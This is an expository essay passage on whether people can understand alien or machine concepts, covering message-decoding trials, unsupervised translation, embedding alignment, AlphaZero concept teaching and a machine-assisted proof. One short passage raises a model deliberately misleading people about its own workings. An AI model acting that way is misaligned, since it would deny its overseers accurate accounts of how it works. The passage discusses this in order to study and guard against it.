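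Finney and Bentley base their objection on the history of deciphering Maya writing. Scholars learned to read Maya numbers and dates long before they could read the rest of the inscriptions. This early success seems to have held them back by encouraging the belief that the signs stood directly for ideas rather than for speech. The carvings on an altar at Copan, in Honduras, show the city's 16 rulers, but some scholars took them for a congress of astronomers. Progress came after 1952, when the Russian scholar Yuri Knorozov treated the signs as syllables and parts of words, and read them with the help of Mayan languages that people still speak.

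The Etruscans left more than 10,000 funerary inscriptions in an alphabet that scholars can read, but no known language is close enough to Etruscan to help translate them, and scholars have found no long parallel text. The Maya specialist Michael Coe says that nobody has translated Etruscan, and that nobody has ever translated a script without knowing its language. Linear B, a script from ancient Crete, fits this rule. Michael Ventris deciphered it without a bilingual text by studying patterns in the signs, but its language turned out to be an early form of Greek.

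When Finney presented the Maya case to a space conference in 1994, members of the audience lectured him about prime numbers and said that mathematics and science were universal languages. They had a point, because Maya scribes wrote for people who already knew the language, while people who write interstellar messages try to help strangers understand them. Finney and Bentley grant that aliens would recognise our numbers and physical constants, but doubt that this would lead them to understand anyone's biology, culture or history. Recognising the Maya numerals did not give scholars that kind of understanding of the Maya.

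### Trials on human readers

*Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes a trial with one author and one main reader. Michael Busch wrote a message with about 75 kilobits of content, repeated about three times on average. To imitate a real detection, he gave Rachel Reddick a version missing the first 10–20% of the message and about 2% of the rest. She tried to decode it, mostly with pencil and paper.

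She first noticed two strings that appeared far more often than any others and in almost equal numbers. They often appeared side by side, always in the same order. She correctly concluded that they were closing and opening brackets. From short statements inside the brackets, she worked out "equals", "does not equal" and the notation for whole numbers, and then arithmetic.

The move from mathematics to physics was the hardest part. Busch used ratios that don't depend on anyone's units, such as the proton's mass divided by the electron's, about 1,836. Once Reddick recognised the units he built from these numbers, she worked through the atoms and some simple molecules to a description of the Sun and its planets, including one with oxygen in its atmosphere. She read the whole message accurately in about 12 hours. Five undergraduates each spent up to an hour on it. Three found the brackets, and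 two of those also found the equals sign and the whole numbers.

This result supports the case for shared constraints, because the mass ratio is a fact about the world that alien physicists could have measured too. But Busch and Reddick had much more in common than physical constraints. Both worked in physical science at Californian universities. Reddick knew that the message was not a picture, and she already knew what the Sun is made of. She also recognised the formulas for water and oxygen and used them as a shortcut. The published decoding gives the constant $e$ as 2.78183 instead of 2.71828. A physicist will easily read past this error, but it might delay someone who had never seen the number.

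Heller ran a much larger trial in 2016. He posted 1,902,341 bits on social media, to be read as seven pages of 359 by 757 dots. Two pages taught counting and prime numbers, and four contained pictures with numbers above them that gave their scale in space and time. By the deadline, less than six weeks later, 71 people working alone or in teams had sent in 66 correct solutions.

Those readers had a lot of help. Heller asked six questions, including how tall the senders were and how long they lived, so people knew to look for a body and a lifespan. He also hinted that the bits formed an image with seven pages. After someone posted a spoiler on 7 May, most of the answers he received were correct, while few of the earlier ones had been. He estimates that people found about half of the solutions independently. One participant noticed that 359 is the largest prime below 360, the number of degrees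 in a circle. Heller hadn't planned this, but people reading a real message couldn't have asked the sender whether the pattern was deliberate.

Heller accepts that no trial on Earth can be blind, because everyone's science has a common history. He could also mark the answers right or wrong, whereas a real message might have several equally plausible readings.

In May 2023, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars beamed a message to Earth for A Sign in Space, an art project by Daniela de Paulis. Only three people knew what the message meant, according to Scientific American, and Nicioli reports in *Alien-like signal from 2023 has been decoded* that the team refused to confirm or deny any guess until the right solution arrived. A community of 5,000 volunteers needed ten days to extract the message from the radio data, according to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024). They found an image of white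 dots on black, which they called the starmap, but could not work out what it meant for about a year.

In June 2024, Ken Chaffin and his daughter Keli solved the *A Sign in Space* message after thousands of hours of work. Its starmap was one state of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. De Paulis's *A Sign in Space Message Decoded* quotes their explanation. The rule rotates each two-by-two block that contains exactly one white dot. After 6,625 steps, the 625 dots form diagrams of five amino acids, which stay on the screen for about a tenth of a second before breaking up. Clusters of one, six, seven and eight dots stand for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, matching their atomic numbers.

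Ken Chaffin had worked with cellular automata as a hobby for decades, and he recognised the amino acids from school chemistry. But nobody has settled what the message means. The rule also works backwards, so the dots can show scattered material coming together as the ingredients of life, or those ingredients falling apart. Chaffin likes the idea that the message shows life spreading through the universe. His daughter thinks it might just be a greeting. De Paulis suspects that people might never agree on the exact meaning of a real alien message either.

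That may be too pessimistic, because her team made a work of art and deliberately left its interpretation open. A sender who wanted us to understand could add more examples. Even so, the volunteers could run the automaton to check whether they had the right picture, but they had no similar way to check what the picture was for.

Riner's *The Contact Hypothesis* includes an editor's account of a much easier trial, a role-play in 2000 in which a team exchanged text with an "alien" artificial intelligence for 50 minutes and managed a simple dialogue. Other people played the machine, which in the story had already learned our languages from the web.

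### More intelligence instead of more context

All these readers were ordinary people with limited time. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) asks what a much more capable civilisation could do. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker and spell out one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have about four million bits, which form a grid. Years of work leave two main theories. One says that the grid is a flat view of a world with five dimensions of space, and the other that it encodes a cellular automaton. A second grid arrives ten years later. It fits small movements in the five-dimensional world and none of the automata, and with later grids people work out much of that world's physics. (In A Sign in Space, the automaton was the right answer.)

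Yudkowsky argues that people badly underestimate how much they could learn from a little data. One more bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but twenty bits could in principle reduce a million possibilities to one. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

The people in the story also test their theories well. They show new students the first 32 rows of a grid and check whether the students' models predict the other 224, much as Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on new names. This test would catch many of the false patterns people see in a starmap.

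Since this is fiction, the author decides whether the clever readers succeed, but the order in which they learn is still informative. They begin with geometry and physics, where a wrong theory soon makes a wrong prediction. They start to learn words only much later, when the senders move objects around and make signs with their tentacles to teach them "rock". This is a form of pointing, so it doesn't settle Quine's question of whether the word refers to rocks or to stages of rocks. Greater intelligence helps a reader think of more hypotheses and reject those that fail, but when two hypotheses predict the same data, the reader needs another reason to choose between them. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner would choose the simpler one, but which one is simpler depends on the vocabulary, as with green and grue.

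The trials support a similar but more modest claim. Readers recover structure, such as the layout of a page or the rules of arithmetic, more easily than meaning. They mostly worked out meaning by recognising something they already knew, such as a physical constant or an amino acid. Alien scientists might know these things too, as Minsky would have expected of arithmetic. But the readers had learned them from other people, so we can't tell how much they would have understood if they had shared only a universe with the sender, and not an education. None of these trials used a receiver with no human background. Animals such as whales might be suitable, but researchers mostly try to interpret whales' calls rather than teach them our language. Language models could now attempt such a message, but they have learned from human writing.

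## Can a translation be found without a teacher or a dictionary?

In unsupervised translation, a program has to learn to map one language or representation to another without any matching examples, so it has even less help than the readers of interstellar messages had. Programs can already do this for some pairs of human languages, such as English and French. If it worked for any two minds in the same world, people could find a good translation of a machine's concepts, where one existed, by comparing structure alone.

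### Choosing the most plausible translation

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked when it should be possible to translate a language as foreign as that of sperm whales without a teacher or a dictionary. All four authors belonged to Project CETI, which studies whale communication.

Their method starts with a collection of whale texts, $x_1, \ldots, x_m$, and no translations. It also needs a family of candidate translators, each a rule $f_\theta$ that turns any whale text into an English one, and a prior, $\rho$, which scores how plausible an English text is as a translation of something a whale might express. The method chooses the candidate whose translations are most plausible overall:

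$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \prod_{i=1}^{m}\rho\big(f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

A language model can supply the prior because it has learned facts as well as grammar. GPT-3, for example, assigned over 1,000 times more probability to a calf nursing from its mother than to a calf nursing from its father. If a candidate translator renders the whale expression for "reef" as "ocean basin", a single sentence such as "I just returned from the ocean basin" may sound fine, but the candidate will eventually produce sentences that place sea turtles in the deep ocean, which GPT-3 rates as unlikely. Over enough text, such improbable translations should show that the translator is wrong.

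### Who eats whom

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with a few sentences about animals. The English collection contains "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (tiny shrimp-like animals). The Welsh collection contains "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog".

"Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence and "eat" is in every English one, so they probably correspond. "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind in the English collection, so "siarc" should be the shark. "Eog" is the only other animal in a sentence with "siarc", which makes it the salmon, and "bennog" must then be the herring. There are 24 ways to match three Welsh animals with four English ones, and only this one turns every Welsh sentence into a sentence from the English collection. (The verb actually means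 "ate", but nothing in the pattern could show that.)

Without "bwytaodd siarc siarc", a second translation fits equally well, in which "siarc" means salmon, "eog" herring and "bennog" mysidacea. To choose between the two translations, the translator needs the Welsh speakers to say something new, because the other two sentences fit both however often they are repeated.

The general result concerns random networks of this kind, in which nodes stand for things like animals and links for facts like who eats whom. With 99% probability, the share of source texts that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most

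$$C\,\frac{\log n}{d\,\alpha^{2}} \;+\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{r\,\log n}{\alpha^{2}\,m}}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $n$ is the number of nodes in the target language's network, and $r$ is the number in the source language's network, each of which has a counterpart in the target. The number of source sentences is $m$. The average number of links per node is $d$, a rough measure of the language's complexity. (In the formal version, this is the average for the source network.) The common ground between the languages is $\alpha$, which is 1 if both networks contain the same links among the nodes they share and close to 0 if their links are almost unrelated.

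More recordings shrink only the second term, because the first doesn't contain $m$. If the common ground $\alpha$ halves, the first term quadruples, and the language has to be four times as complex to bring it back down. The second term doubles, and offsetting that takes four times as many sentences. Complexity helps the translator because a node with many links is harder to confuse with another.

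The guarantee is very loose. With the constants in the formal version, it doesn't cover a language of 1,000 concepts, each linked to half of the others, even if the two networks agree completely. Goldwasser and colleagues did find that translation improved with common ground and complexity in simulations with ten or fewer nodes. Random networks are also a favourable case because they rarely contain symmetries. If two real species of fish have the same prey and predators, the network can't show which is which.

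### Shared nonsense

Goldwasser and colleagues also studied a model with no sentence structure. It relies on the fact that some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", make no sense in any language because of how the world works. A wrong translator will sometimes turn a sensible whale text into nonsense, which the prior will reject.

A rough calculation shows how much data this takes. Let $\alpha$ now be the share of possible texts that are nonsense, and suppose a candidate mistranslates a share $\varepsilon$ of the $m$ source texts. Each mistake has a probability $\alpha$ of producing nonsense, so the candidate escapes detection with a probability of about $e^{-\alpha\varepsilon m}$. To eliminate all the bad candidates in a family of $|\Theta|$, this probability has to be below about $1/|\Theta|$, which leaves an error of roughly

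$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{\ln|\Theta|}{\alpha m}$$

The theorem has the same form, except that recording more texts stops helping once $m$ exceeds the number of different texts in the language. Suppose a translator takes 1,000 bits to specify and a tenth of texts are nonsense. Getting the error down to 5% would take about 140,000 texts. By the same reasoning, a learner with a correct translation of every text would need about 14,000. In this model, translation without a dictionary is possible but takes about ten times as many texts.

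The calculation also shows why the translator must be simple. If the family included every possible pairing of whale texts with English ones, $\ln|\Theta|$ would be enormous, and some wrong pairing would always look sensible. Researchers who allow arbitrarily complicated maps from a network to an algorithm have the same problem.

### A mermaid's translation

Both theorems assume that a correct translator exists, that it is in the family, and that the prior never rules out its translations. Goldwasser and colleagues explain "correct" by imagining a mermaid who is fluent in English and the whales' language. Whales sense their surroundings by echolocation, for which English has few words, so she might sometimes have to write "(something about echolocation)". The theorems show only that the data would identify a good translator, but finding it might take an impractical amount of computation.

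Whale communication may not meet these conditions. If most of it consists of greetings or songs rather than statements about the world, a wrong translation would seldom produce nonsense.

Biologists have usually learned what animal calls mean by watching behaviour. In 1980, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recorded alarm calls to wild vervet monkeys in Kenya. Leopard alarms sent the listeners up trees, and eagle alarms made them look up. In 2024, Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues, working with Project CETI, found that sperm whales systematically combine rhythm, tempo and other features of their click sequences. The theory requires this kind of complexity, but the researchers did not learn from it what any of the sequences mean.

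Behaviour can also expose errors in a translation that sounds fluent. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. But if a translator renders a call as "leopard" and the monkeys that hear it stay on the ground, their behaviour suggests the translation is wrong.

### Translating between text encoders

Unsupervised translation is easier to test on neural networks, where data is plentiful and researchers can check the answers. A text encoder turns a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings from the same encoder, but two encoders usually give the same passage completely different numbers.

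*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced vec2vec, a program that learns to translate between the embeddings of two encoders. It trained on a million embeddings from each, with no passage in common. In the adversarial part of the training, a second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, while the translator learns to produce embeddings that the second network classifies as genuine. But a translator could pass this test by turning every embedding of a passage about football into a convincing embedding of a passage about cookery. Two further requirements make this kind of error less likely. The first, cycle consistency, is that translating an embedding into the other encoder's space and back must return the original. The second is that passages that were similar before translation must still be similar afterwards.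 For one pair of encoders, dropping either requirement reduced vec2vec's accuracy from 91% to zero.

A translated embedding counted as correct if the closest of 8,192 genuine embeddings came from the same passage. Across the 20 directions of translation between five encoders, vec2vec was correct 82–100% of the time. Six of those directions are weak evidence because they connect encoders built on the same base model, whose embeddings match almost perfectly without translation. In the other 14, untranslated embeddings matched about 0% of the time, and vec2vec still reached 82–100%.

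The same translators did much worse on medical records, which were unlike the questions and Wikipedia passages they had learned from. Accuracy ranged from 1% to 60% across those 14 directions and was below 25% in ten of them. Even the worst translator kept some of the meaning, though it lost most of the detail. It ranked the right record about 1,400th of 8,192 on average, whereas guessing would put it near 4,100th.

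A much simpler method works at least as well on ordinary text. In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) sorted each encoder's embeddings into 20 clusters, then matched clusters across encoders by their pattern of similarities to the other clusters. After repeating this 30 times, he used the combined matches to estimate a rotation from one space to the other, then refined it. Accuracy was 96–100% in all 20 directions. The method used 60,000 sentences and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. Because a rotation is a very simple transformation, this is good evidence that the encoders arrange passages in nearly the same way.

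However, all of these encoders learned from human text and were built for the same purpose, so they have much more in common than a person and a whale do. The experiments also translate only between sets of numbers, which people can't read. Jha and colleagues did recover information from up to 80% of a set of 50 company emails, given only embeddings from an encoder they treated as unknown. But they did this by translating those embeddings into the embeddings of a second encoder, which they already knew how to turn back into text. If nobody could read either encoder's embeddings, even a perfect translation between them would not help people understand them.

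The linear method has also worked on brain data as well as text. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) used it to translate between different people's brain responses to images, without using any information about which responses came from the same image. But human brains are very similar to one another, so the method may not work as well between a human and a machine.

### Matching pictures with words

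Vision and language models are a harder test because they learn from different kinds of data. The first attempts were small. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025), Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers took ten classes, such as cats and aeroplanes, and averaged many images and several text prompts for each. Out of about 3.6 million possible pairings of images with words, they looked for the one that best preserved the distances between classes. With the best vision model, the method matched 80% of the classes correctly on one set of images and 100% on another.

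For larger problems, matching was accurate mainly with fewer than 40 classes. Schnaus and colleagues had also used the correct pairing to select classes that the two models arranged in similar ways, which someone without a dictionary could not have done.

By October 2026, researchers had applied the method to individual photographs and captions rather than classes. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) combined seven vision models with three language models. They fitted each translation on photographs from one half of a dataset and captions from the other, so that no photograph had its own caption in the data. Like Dar, they matched clusters first and then refined a rotation. Their error measure is the average share of captions that rank above the correct one, which is 0 for a perfect translation and 0.5 for guessing. Their average error was 0.154,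 while vec2vec's was close to 0.5. In a collection of 40,000 captions, an error of 0.154 would place about 6,000 wrong captions above the correct one on average. This is enough to identify the type of scene or object but not the details, much as one would expect if vision and language models share mainly broad categories.

The rotation is hard to find because the simplest statistics, the average and the spread, contain no information about it. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves this for representations rescaled to vary equally in every direction. Rotating the points in such a representation leaves their average and spread unchanged, just as turning a ball leaves its outline unchanged. Researchers can find the rotation only from finer irregularities, such as a dense clump of animal pictures.

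Balestriero and LeCun trained a text model to give similar embeddings to different descriptions of the same image. When they matched it with a vision model, the error was 0.018. A model of the same size, trained on the same texts to predict the next word, had an error of 0.287. But Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model about 70 times larger, also reached 0.018. The matching step used no pairs of images and texts, but some of what it matched depended on such pairs. An AI captioner had written two of the three descriptions of each image, and it relied on a vision model trained on images paired with text.

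### When a wrong translation scores better

Translation between a single vision model and a single language model is still unreliable. In *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026), it failed in 68 of 105 attempts, where failure meant an error above 0.05. Yin and colleagues then pooled all the vision models into one representation and all the language models into another before matching the two. Pooling doesn't require a dictionary, because every vision model has processed the same photographs and every language model the same captions. None of the 105 pooled translations failed, and the average error fell from 0.146 to 0.010.

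The pooled translations also helped explain the earlier failures. The program looks for the rotation that brings the two sets of points closest together. In 44 of the 48 milder failures, the better translation scored higher on this measure, but the program had not found it. In 15 of the 17 failures that were close to guessing, the wrong translation scored higher, so more searching would not have helped.

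Pooling did not solve this second problem for medical scans and their reports, or for molecules and their descriptions, where errors stayed at about 0.5. When Yin and colleagues supplied the correct pairs, a rotation brought the error down to 0.15 for the scans and 0.056 for the molecules. So a fairly good translation existed, but a wrong one scored better on the program's measure. A different measure might work better. These programs compare only the shapes of two clouds of points and, unlike Goldwasser's prior, use no information about which translations make sense.

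It is also hard to tell in advance which cases will work. Schnaus and colleagues found that the similarity measure CKA predicts success well across several sciences, but calculating it requires matched pairs. Yin and colleagues instead checked whether translations between other models picked the same matches. This check separated good translations from bad ones better than the program's own score did, but a cutoff they set using one collection of photographs rejected 13 of 20 successful translations for another collection.

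People who study a neural network usually have at least a small dictionary, because they can show the network a picture of a dog and record how it responds. Even a few entries help a lot. With 20 known pairs, the method of Schnaus and colleagues did at least as well as five of seven competing methods with 1,000.

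## Can people learn concepts that machines have and they lack?

The last step in the argument is that people can understand a machine's concept once someone has found it. The best tests come from fields where machines have gone beyond human knowledge, such as chess, Go and, since 2026, mathematics.

People might fail to follow a machine in such a field for several reasons. A concept may be unfamiliar because nobody has needed it or thought of it before, in which case people can be taught it. It may be too long, with parts that are each easy to understand but too numerous to keep in mind, in which case a shorter account can solve the problem. Or it may be alien, so that no teaching would help, as Nagel thought some truths might be for us.

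### Four grandmasters and a self-taught chess program

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people concepts that AlphaZero uses and people lack. They described this work in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of their 2023 paper.

They had no list of such concepts, so they started from AlphaZero's choices. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and picks the one it rates highest. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference, and that this concept corresponds to a direction $v$ in the network's activation space. If $z_t^+$ stands for the activations at step $t$ of the preferred continuation, and $z_t^-$ for those at the same step of a worse one, they looked for

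$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every step } t$$

The condition requires the preferred continuation to contain at least as much of the concept as the alternative at every step. The difference must exceed some margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, keeps the concept simple by leaving most entries at zero. To find advanced concepts, the team used positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves.

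Two filters then removed most of the candidates. The first tested whether another program could learn the concept. The team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on the others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested for novelty. The team ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, and kept a concept only if the main directions in the network's activations for AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those for the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

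The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

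| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept statistically significant and give a standard error of 0.12. But with five concepts showing no gain, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. The study also had no comparison group, and the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. The team accepts this possibility but thinks players this strong do so anyway.

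In one puzzle that illustrates the concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5 and retreated to e3 only after a black pawn advanced to h6 to attack it. Although the detour takes an extra move, it draws the pawn to h6, which weakens the black king's position. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6. The grandmaster missed all four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and solved two of four afterwards.

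Another concept involved valuing space and active pieces above material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a new puzzle afterwards, because it seemed to let Black keep an extra pawn. The scores may understate what the players learned, because in their written comments after the lesson, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one.

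Even the successful pupils had learned mainly to predict more of AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for a given concept have in common. They describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any such label oversimplifies. A player can have a feel for a kind of position without being able to explain it, and much human chess knowledge is probably like this. But interpretability researchers want more than such a feel, because they want to understand why a system computes as it does.

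The filters also limit what we can infer about alien concepts, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability. The first filter removed 97.6% of candidates. These may include many ordinary concepts that no suitable student lacked, as well as some that were too hard to teach. The success rate of eight of 13 is therefore little evidence about AlphaZero's concepts in general.

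### What Go players learned

Go offers a less controlled test with many more pupils. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and players soon had free programs of similar strength to study. *Computers and chess masters* cites Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' moves was fairly stable until the first of these programs came out in early 2017, and then improved for almost two years. It also cites Shin and colleagues, who compared players who had access to the programs with players serving in the Korean army, who did not. Only those with access improved significantly, which suggests that the programs caused the improvement.

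*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looks for a change in playing style by measuring how strongly the fate of each group of stones depends on what happens elsewhere on the board. In professional games, this interdependence was steady from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high, close to the level in games between strong programs. The rise began before AlphaGo, although weaker programs that were improving around 2008 may have contributed. Professionals still find highly interdependent positions difficult. In evenly balanced games, they made more errors as the fights accumulated, while the programs' error rates seemed to stay low.

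*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that separates learning an idea from discovering it. In the experiment, 1,155 people chose paths through networks of points. The best strategy was to accept several early losses and so reach links worth 400 points each. One of the 600 people in groups without machines discovered this strategy, whereas a learning program found it in less than five minutes.

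In 15 other groups, three such programs played alongside five people, but only in the first of five generations. People in each later generation chose a player from the previous one, watched that player's moves and copied them before playing alone. In nine of these groups, people were still using the strategy in the last generation. Between 30% and 50% of participants in the later generations also described it in writing.

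These people already had the concept they needed, since everyone understands giving something up now to gain more later, but they had no reason to try it in this game. The same may be true of many of AlphaZero's ideas. Grandmasters already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but seldom combined them as AlphaZero did. Schut and colleagues suggest that players are held back by rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, and by limits that AlphaZero doesn't have. For example, a tired player who is winning has good reason to simplify the game, but AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to finish quickly.

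### New words for machine concepts

Players can improve without being able to say what they have learned. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) points out that nobody has yet identified the general concept behind AlphaGo's most famous move, move 37 of its second game against Lee. The paper proposes coining new words for machine concepts, as chess players coined "fork" and "pin".

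Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words partly because familiar ones mislead. If researchers find a unit that responds to happy and unhappy reviews and call it the "sentiment" unit, they will tend to assume that it matches the human idea. A new word would remind them to check. Hewitt and colleagues prefer a new word to a long description in ordinary language because a word is easier to build on. If we had to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one, they argue, we would find it hard to talk about houseboats and courthouses.

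Their method teaches the new word to the machine first. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a vector. The researchers add a word and train only its vector, so that using the word in a request produces one kind of answer rather than another. In one trial, they had Gemma, a Google model, score several of its own answers to each question, and trained a word to favour the answers it scored highest. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested with "extremely" before the new word, and 3.2 to those requested with "extremely not" before it. The favoured answers tended to be effusive, and Gemma refused a request for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe.

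We learn something about Gemma's standards from this, but we can describe it in words we already have. The new word lets people refer to the machine's concept, but they still have to find out what the concept covers.

In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven kinds of answer, including flattering, incorrect and single-sentence ones. They then asked Gemma what each word meant, though it had never seen a definition of any of them. For the word that produced incorrect answers, it described a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. The researchers tested such descriptions by putting them into requests in place of the new word. On average, the new words moved Gemma's answers 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the examples it had trained on. Longer descriptions, which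 another model had summarised from Gemma's replies, moved them 83% of the way.

Single-word synonyms did worse, but some had surprising effects. One of Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer also made Gemma's replies more flattering.

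Anyone can now learn that "lack" makes these models answer briefly, but people still have no explanation that would let them predict the next such word. The two models might have learned the association from similar training, but the experiment doesn't show where it came from. The result also shows a weakness in the test, because a description can control a model well and still mean nothing to a person.

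### Machines as teachers

A language model can answer questions in conversation, which AlphaZero could not do for the grandmasters. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models should teach people how the models work. The model would keep track of what the learner knows and choose explanations slightly beyond that. For example, a version of AlphaZero that could talk might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, then name a new concept, set puzzles about it and answer questions. The paper's examples are hypothetical.

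Kim and colleagues suggest two ways to test whether the pupil has understood the machine's concept. If researchers can check when the concept applies, they can ask the pupil to predict this in new cases. Otherwise, they can measure whether the pupil gets better at something the concept should help with, such as winning chess games. The first test is more informative, since the pupil might improve for many other reasons. Neither test would show that the pupil knows why the machine uses the concept.

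Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, Kim and colleagues also suggest using language models as stand-in pupils during development. But the word "lack" carried over from one model to another, so a simulated pupil might pass a lesson that would baffle a person.

A model that teaches people its concepts may also be wrong about itself. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who produce grammatical sentences easily but often can't state the rules. A model might also mislead people on purpose, so they recommend inspecting a network's internals directly when safety is at stake. Conversation could still help in those cases if researchers altered part of a network while asking the model to explain the effects, and looked for contradictions.

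### Designs that work before anyone knows why

People can use a machine's discovery without understanding it. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to configure a reprogrammable chip to distinguish a high tone from a low one. Some parts of the chip had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. The solution depended on physical properties of the chip that engineers normally design around. Thompson and Paul Layzell later explained much, but not all, of how the circuit worked.

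The physicist Mario Krenn had a similar experience with Melvin, a program that he and his colleagues wrote to design experiments in quantum optics. One of its designs puzzled them until they recognised in it an arrangement that other physicists had devised in the early 1990s. They then developed the idea into a more general technique. In this case the team learned an idea that was new to them but that other people already had.

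Brinkmann and colleagues point out that AlphaGo gave people new intuitions about Go, but AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has not yet done the same for how proteins fold. They class AlphaFold's success as a discovery that people can't learn, but that seems premature. There may be a compact rule that nobody has extracted, or the program may rely on a huge number of small regularities with no compact rule behind them.

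Carter, in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), worries that AI systems will produce a lot of science like this, expressed in concepts that don't match ours. Millions of people already take metformin for diabetes, though its mechanism is still partly unclear after 70 years. But metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, so researchers knew where it had come from and how to test it. Carter argues for systems whose job is to explain discoveries rather than make them.

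### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics is a good place to look for alien concepts because a machine's proofs can be checked. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, according to the hypothesis, all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude, and released the proof on 20 November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

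The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted its statement of the hypothesis. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement, and several separate programs checked the reasoning. People therefore know precisely what Claude and Alpöge proved and that the proof is correct.

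They know much less about why it works. Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that Alpöge released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At five minutes a page, reading that much would take about ten years full-time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

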